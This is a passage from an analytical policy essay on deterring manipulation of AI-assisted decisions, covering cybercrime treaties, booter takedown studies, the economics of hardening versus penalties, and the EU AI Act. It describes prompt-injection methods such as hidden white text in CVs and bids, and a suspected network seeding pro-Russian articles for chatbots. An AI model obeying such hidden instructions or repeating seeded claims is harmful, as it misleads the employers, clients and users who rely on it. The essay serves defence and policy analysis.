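The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime is usually called the Budapest Convention. Vatis, in *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, explains that it aims to bring national laws closer together, improve investigations and increase cooperation between countries. Its members must criminalize certain acts, which makes dual criminality easier to satisfy. The Cybercrime Information Center lists computer-related fraud among these acts, under Article 8. That article requires a loss of property and a dishonest attempt to gain from it, so it may cover a rigged loan but not a rigged peer review.

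The convention also lets a member ask another to preserve computer records quickly, before it sends the full request for them. If a member refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its citizen, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors when the other country asks.

By 2 June 2026 the convention had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia and China are not among them. A newer protocol would let investigators ask a service provider in another member country directly for a customer's details, which could make foreign manipulators much easier to identify. The protocol needs five parties to take effect and had four in June: Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had signed but not ratified it.

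The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach further. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 countries signed it when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, and that it will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, thought at the time that 40 ratifications should not take long. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, and the United States had done neither (Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, gives these figures). Its members also have no agreed rules for their meetings, because countries disagree about the role of outside organisations, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

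The UN treaty's signatories include Iran and North Korea, which have never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, but with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. A reservation is a formal statement that a country won't be bound by part of a treaty.

Ratifying the UN convention against cybercrime doesn't guarantee that a country will extradite suspects. Azerbaijan and Vietnam ratified it in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Vietnam declared that it would treat the convention as a legal basis for extradition only with countries that do the same, and that the convention's provisions would not apply directly in Vietnamese law.

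The UN convention provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Fraud in Britain and computer fraud in Germany would qualify, but Brazil's offence of procedural fraud, which has a two-year maximum, would not. Wider cooperation also carries a risk because some governments use cybercrime laws against their critics, so a country that receives a request about an alleged manipulator will sometimes have good reason to refuse. A UN meeting planned for January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, and Propp sees the meeting as an opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

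### What happened after countries joined the Budapest Convention

The best evidence on whether such treaties deter anyone concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) covers attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a university summary (HKUST, 2017), 23 of the countries had signed the Budapest Convention, 12 of them with reservations.

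Enforcing the convention reduced attacks on a country's computers by an average of 11.8%, and by as much as 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations. Attacks did not decline in countries with reservations, and one reservation, about preserving computer data for other countries, was associated with more attacks. This suggests that attackers care whether police in different countries will help each other. Hui and colleagues also quote someone on a hacker forum who advised readers to learn the laws and "Use them to your advantage".

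Attacks in countries that did not enforce the convention increased, so some of the reduction came from attacks shifting to those countries. Countries also chose when to join, and may have improved their policing or computer security around the same time, so the 68.7% figure in particular may overstate the convention's effect.

### Arrests, takedowns and advertisements

By 2014 people could also buy denial-of-service attacks. Websites called booters attack a chosen target for a subscription of $10 or $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers trying to disconnect opponents from online games. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action affected this market. They counted attacks each week using decoy computers that attackers tried to exploit, then compared the counts after each intervention with those predicted from the trend and the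 season.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the authors of the attack software Mirai, and police take other action, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
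| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks fell sharply after the Mirai sentences, but the fall varied widely between countries and coincided with other disruptions. Closing many services together, or the forum where customers found them, had longer-lasting effects than closing one service. But after Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge.

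The cheapest measure, which cost only a few thousand pounds, seemed to work best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts aimed at people searching for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Many customers had believed that booters were practically legal, and the adverts told them otherwise. Collier and colleagues don't think the adverts worked by making customers recalculate their risk.

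Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries and found mixed effects, with no clear overall reduction in attacks. The British campaign's success may have depended on its timing or audience, so an institution that copies the campaign should measure whether it works.

A much larger police operation began in December 2022. Police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters and arrested seven people. They seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2019 study, helped police choose the targets and then studied the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

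Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters that police closed in May returned, typically within two days. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first operation but recovered within about six weeks, and the second operation had almost no effect. The initial drop may overstate the first operation's effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas.

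The operation still did lasting damage to many of the businesses. The booters that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and 23 of the original 48 never came back. Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest on a hacker forum than five years earlier. But the number of victims, which is what matters to targets such as banks and schools, soon returned to normal because customers found other ways to attack.

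### How far do these findings carry over?

Manipulating an AI-assisted decision may not be a crime, and the victim may never find out, whereas denial-of-service attacks are clearly illegal in most countries and victims notice them immediately. These differences suggest that foreign police will deter manipulators even less than they deter people who use booters to launch such attacks.

Police acting against booters also had only a small number of businesses to target. Some manipulation has similar suppliers, such as the free tool behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied, or agencies that sell better rankings in AI search. Closing one could stop many customers at once, at least for a while, but it would not stop an applicant who types white text into a CV without help.

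The adverts may transfer best to hiring. Job applicants who learned about white text from social media may think of it as a clever tip, just as booter customers thought their attacks were legal. An employer can correct that belief on its application page, in any country and at almost no cost. It should say that hidden text breaks the rules and leads to rejection, not that it is a crime, because that would be false in many places.

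People who use booters usually want nothing from the organisation they attack, so only the police can punish them. Most foreign applicants, authors and bidders want something that the institution can refuse, so its own penalties are much more certain for them than any penalty a treaty can provide.

### Manipulators with a government behind them

Extradition is almost useless against someone who works for a foreign government, because that government is unlikely to hand over its own agents and may reward them. Companies that run chatbots also have nothing to withhold from a government that wants the chatbots to repeat its version of a war, because it doesn't need a contract or job from them.

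The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are hard to use and attract few human readers, so the project suspected that they were meant for AI systems, either as training data or as search results.

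Researchers disagree about whether this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

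The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's result is closer to a worst case because some of its prompts were leading or imitated a person trying to spread the claim. Alyukov and colleagues think the failures occurred mainly where reliable sources had written little about a subject, which leaves a chatbot with few alternatives. The network could still do harm if that is right, because someone who wants to influence a chatbot could choose obscure subjects on purpose. But their explanation suggests a remedy that needs no punishment, since developers can give unreliable sites less weight and have chatbots decline to answer when they find nothing better. Both tests used chatbots from 2025, so neither percentage is a good guide to current ones.

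Governments respond to foreign agents they can't arrest mainly by indicting them, imposing sanctions on them or publicly naming them. An indictment makes travel risky for the people charged. But in 2018 American prosecutors charged Concord, a Russian company accused of funding an online campaign to influence the 2016 election, and two years later they dropped the charge. Concord had hired American lawyers to fight the case, which gave it a way to seek sensitive information, and a conviction would have brought it almost no punishment.

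Sanctions freeze the assets of the people and firms listed and stop other companies from doing business with them. They should have more effect on a web-hosting firm or a marketing contractor with foreign customers than on an intelligence officer who keeps all his money at home. Public attribution does little harm to such an officer, particularly if his government denies everything. It may be most useful for helping AI developers and search services decide which sites to distrust, which is a form of hardening.

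It is hard to know how much any of these measures deter, because nobody can observe the campaigns that a government decided not to run. The case of the pro-Russian hacking group NoName057 is discouraging. In July 2025 police raided its denial-of-service network in 12 countries and made arrests in France and Spain. According to GFCE (2025), the group stopped choosing new targets on 15 July and resumed eight days later.

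### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Attackers are now moving much faster than the countries negotiating treaties. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a clear increase in attacks using AI agents since September, often with cheap open models. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. AI is thought to have played a part in many of these breaches, but some of the increase could reflect better detection or reporting.

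Most of these incidents are break-ins, not attempts to manipulate an AI system's decisions, so they don't show that manipulation rose by the same amount. But someone anywhere in the world can use the same cheap models to write thousands of false applications or planted web pages. A single request for foreign evidence might take six months. If the Japanese rate continued, the regulator would receive more than 9,000 new reports in that time.

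The British agency thought the attacks were faster and cheaper than earlier ones but of the same kind, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. An institution can take those precautions immediately, whatever happens to the UN convention. It should still keep the original files and report serious cases, because a suspect who can't be arrested today may later travel to a country that will arrest them.

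## Do hardening and penalties replace or strengthen each other?

An institution whose ordinary security stops nearly all attacks may see little reason to punish anyone. Whether it should still punish attackers depends on whether hardening makes penalties more or less useful.

### When one reduces the value of the other

A lender might face 200 manipulation attempts a year, of which 30% succeed. Penalties would halve the number of attempts, and hardening would cut the success rate to 10%.

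| What the lender uses | Attempts | Success rate | Successful manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Penalties | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Hardening | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Without hardening, the penalties prevent 30 successes a year, but with it they prevent only ten. If each success costs the lender $5,000 and the penalties cost $100,000 a year to run, they save $150,000 without hardening and only $50,000 with it, so a lender that has hardened its system should drop them. Economists would call hardening and penalties substitutes here, because having more of one makes the other less valuable. Invisible text is the clearest case, because a program that deletes all of it leaves no successes for a penalty to prevent.

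### When each needs the other

For the building firm in the earlier examples, hardening and penalties are instead complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. The firm expects to gain $29,500 by hiding an instruction in its bid, and would lose $50,000 if punished. If its client punishes a quarter of all attempts, the expected penalty is $12,500, which is too small to deter the firm. Hardening that cuts the chance of success from 30% to 10% won't deter it either, because it still expects to gain $9,500. With both, the firm expects to lose $3,000, so it doesn't try. Penalties add most when hardening has reduced the expected gain from manipulation but not eliminated it.

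Hardening and punishment can also use some of the same tools. A scanner that removes hidden text can first save a copy as evidence. When a file arrives, the institution can also record its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. This makes it much harder for a submitter to claim that somebody added the text later. Logs of what the model read and wrote help engineers fix a weakness and help a committee judge whether an attempt affected the result. All this takes little extra work once the scanner exists.

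Good filters also leave investigators with fewer cases. If a conference faces 1,000 attempts a year and its staff can investigate 25, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of being investigated. An upload page that refuses files with white text might block 950 clumsy attempts. If slower checks flag the other 50, the staff can investigate half of them. The people behind those 50 are probably the most skilled and determined, so the conference has the most to gain from deterring them.

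### Silent filtering and repeated attempts

A filter that deletes hidden text without any consequence lets the manipulator change the wording and try again for free. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. If attempts are independent and nobody can return after a ban, a manipulator who keeps trying succeeds before being banned with probability

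*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

| Success rate per attempt | No failures lead to a ban | 5% of failures do | 20% of failures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 0.5% |

Without bans, everyone who keeps trying eventually succeeds, and better hardening only delays this. If each failed attempt carries even a 5% chance of a ban, cutting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% lowers the manipulator's overall chance of success from 69% to 17%. This matters most for search services and marketplaces, where people can submit material as often as they like. Repeated attempts are a much smaller threat to a conference with one deadline a year.

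### Should institutions punish blocked attempts?

The judge in Parauapebas and ICML both treated failed attempts as misconduct, and the calculation above supports doing so. The main objection is the risk of false accusation, which matters far more when the response is a ban than when it is deleting a line.

One compromise is to warn people after the first blocked attempt and punish them after the second. Of every 1,000 CVs that hireEZ's scanner flagged, about 140 probably came from honest applicants. If a warning leads 95% of those applicants to fix their templates, the scanner will flag seven of them again. If a fifth of the 860 manipulators try again and the scanner catches them all, it will flag 172 manipulators a second time. About 96% of second flags would then identify manipulators, compared with 86% of first flags.

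But this policy allows everybody one attempt without a penalty, which is too lenient when a single success is worth a lot. A lawyer or a company bidding for a $100,000 contract should be penalized for the first attempt, after a proper investigation. Manipulators can also learn from warnings which tricks the scanner catches. An institution can delay this by sending warnings only after it has made its decision.

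### Visible and hidden protection

Whether manipulators know about an institution's defences also affects other institutions. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, explains why by comparing bars on a house's windows with a safe inside it. A burglar can see the bars from the street but won't discover the safe until after breaking in.

| Effect | Bars on one house | A safe in one house | Safes in every house |
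|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar chooses another house | Yes | No | No |
| A burglar who gets in takes less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burglary pays less, so there is less of it | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

Bars can push burglars towards the neighbours, so householders may spend more on them than the neighbourhood as a whole would want. Safes would reduce burglary if every house had one, but one more safe makes almost no difference to burglars in general, so householders buy fewer than they would agree to buy as a group.

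People with hidden protection have a reason to advertise it, for instance with a car-window sticker about an alarm. Shavell points out that if people without alarms can get the sticker, thieves will soon stop believing it. Applicants may likewise stop believing employers' warnings about scanning if many of the employers who give them don't scan.

Shavell treats theft as a transfer from one person to another, so society loses only the resources that go into precautions and the effort that goes into stealing. This assumption fits manipulation less well, because a rigged hiring decision can leave the employer with a worse employee as well as moving the job from one applicant to another.

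### Trackers and immobilisers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch it on and follow the signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so they can't avoid those cars. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crimes hardly changed.

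The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports an estimate of one fewer car theft a year for every three Lojack trackers in central cities. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with trackers, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and were three times as likely to make an arrest. Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, although some of that drop may have had other causes.

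These effects are surprisingly large given how few cars had trackers. Only 2% of cars had one five years after Lojack entered a city, according to *Lojack*, the University of Notre Dame's teaching slides on the study. But professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have trackers, someone who steals 50 cars has a 78% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, which may lead police to the workshop where the thief's partners dismantle the cars. In Los Angeles, Lojack helped break up 53 of these workshops.

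Buyers and their insurers received less than 10% of the benefit, and most of it went to people who had not bought a tracker. As a result, people bought far fewer trackers than would have been best for society. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas the social benefit of an extra tracker had been up to 15 times its social cost.

In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had the same tracker because Ford installed it in certain models in four states and its dealers publicised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year, but thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year. Publicity had made the trackers work more like window bars, which can divert crime to other targets, although about four-fifths of the reduction was not displaced.

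The engine immobiliser, which prevents thieves from starting a car without its key, is a purer example of hardening because it doesn't help police catch anyone. The European Union made it compulsory in all new cars from October 1998, but manufacturers adopted it at different times for different models. This helped van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, separate its effect from other changes across 24 models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. Cars with the device had a 72% lower risk of theft, but the risk for older cars without it rose by about 26%, leaving an estimated net reduction of 46%.

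The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a lower net reduction of 40%. It also estimates that preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700.

Russell Webster summarises research by Nick Morgan and colleagues comparing countries that adopted car immobilisers at different speeds. The devices had a limited effect at first, while thieves could switch to older cars without them, but theft fell sharply once most cars had them.

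### How far AI systems resemble cars

A hiring platform could copy Lojack by making unannounced checks. It might verify the work history of people applying to a randomly chosen 10% of employers, without saying which. It would suspend applicants who lied from the whole platform, which would protect the other employers too. An applicant who sent the same false CV to 40 employers would have a 98.5% chance of reaching at least one covered by the checks. Someone who applied to only five would have a 41% chance, so the checks would work best against people who send many applications.

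Displacement may be a smaller problem in hiring than in car theft, because a thief can steal only one car at a time, while an applicant can send the same doctored CV to every employer in a city. If one employer announces that it scans for hidden text, the applicant can send it a clean CV and keep sending the doctored one to the others, who are no worse off than before.

Lojack also protected other car owners partly by getting thieves arrested. An employer's scanner that only deletes hidden text doesn't protect other employers in this way.

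Attacks and defences also spread faster among AI systems than among cars. Thieves took about ten years to get round the immobiliser by reprogramming the car's electronics, and occasional thieves lacked the skill to do it. A new prompt injection can spread online in a day, and anyone can paste it. But a software company can update all its customers at once, whereas replacing nearly every old car takes about 25 years. If suppliers switch on protection by default, manipulators will soon have few unprotected systems left to attack.

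The immobiliser's long success also shows that a defence can work even when its details are public, since the EU's rules contained detailed specifications for the device. An institution can safely say that its model reads only images of pages, because an attacker who knows this still can't make the model see white text on a white page. It should keep any list of banned phrases secret, because an attacker who knows the list can reword the text to avoid them.

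### Why institutions may protect themselves too little

An institution that expects punishment to deter manipulators may neglect its own defences. Using a large Dutch crime survey, Vollaard and Koning found in *The effect of police on crime, disorder and victim precaution* that higher police numbers reduced both crime and the precautions people took against it. Taking fewer precautions can be sensible, because a household on a well-patrolled street may not need a better lock. It is a mistake if the threat of punishment reaches only some offenders. A lender that relies on prosecution may deter local borrowers with steady jobs and still lose money to people abroad using stolen names.

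Institutions may also underestimate the risk. Van Ours and Vollaard note that the average American household is burgled only once every 40 years, and that many people take precautions against rare losses only after suffering one. A lender may not notice such a loss, and so may not take precautions even after suffering one.

In other cases, somebody else bears the loss. Simon Field, a researcher at Britain's Home Office, argued that American car owners had little reason to prevent theft because most of the cost fell on insurance premiums and government budgets. He wanted the government to require built-in security in every car. An employer whose AI system is easy to manipulate is in a similar position, because much of the harm falls on honest applicants it never interviews.

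### Who should pay for protection?

Many people feel that victims should not have to protect themselves from wrongdoing. A conference that trusts its authors has done nothing wrong, and honest authors' fees help pay for any scanners it buys. A duty to harden can also let manipulators excuse themselves by arguing that the conference should have protected its software better.

The opposing argument is that the institution running the AI system (the operator) can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. Shavell writes that it would be absurd for the state to lock everybody's doors, since owners can do this far more easily and know where their houses are vulnerable. Similarly, a court can clean a file far more cheaply than it can investigate one afterwards.

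These arguments can both be right, because deciding who should prevent a wrong doesn't settle who is to blame for it. A burglar deserves the same sentence whether or not the door was locked, and a manipulator can likewise deserve the full penalty even if the operator was careless.

An employer also differs from a burgled householder because its weak system harms honest applicants too, and they can't install a filter themselves. The employer chose to use AI, usually to save money, so it is fair for the employer to pay to make the system safe.

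Not every operator should have to build its own defences. A small charity can't test a model against skilled attackers, but its software supplier can test it once for thousands of customers. The immobiliser rule similarly placed the duty on manufacturers instead of drivers.

### The AI Act's duty to harden

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The list of high-risk uses does not include academic peer review or ordinary web search.

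The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden instruction fits that description well, though the article doesn't mention prompt injection by name. An invented salary probably doesn't fit, because it exploits the lender's trust rather than a weakness in the software.

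Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. If stray text from a template raises an applicant's score, the supplier may therefore have a problem to fix even though nobody meant to cheat.

Governments enforce the Act with penalties, so Europe is using deterrence to get suppliers to harden their systems. This should be easier than deterring manipulators, because a company that sells hiring software in Europe is identifiable and has assets and customers to lose, while a person trying to fool the software may be anonymous, penniless or abroad.

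The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The *Omnibus* cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. That is a reasonable excuse, since suppliers can't easily tell how much security is "appropriate" without a standard. But the postponement leaves job applicants without this protection for another 16 months.

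Some systems may escape the duty for much longer. If a supplier puts a system on the market before the new date, the rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier therefore has a reason to release hiring software in November 2027 instead of January 2028. An employer that doesn't want to wait can write Article 15's requirements into its contract with the supplier and also require the software to keep the original files.
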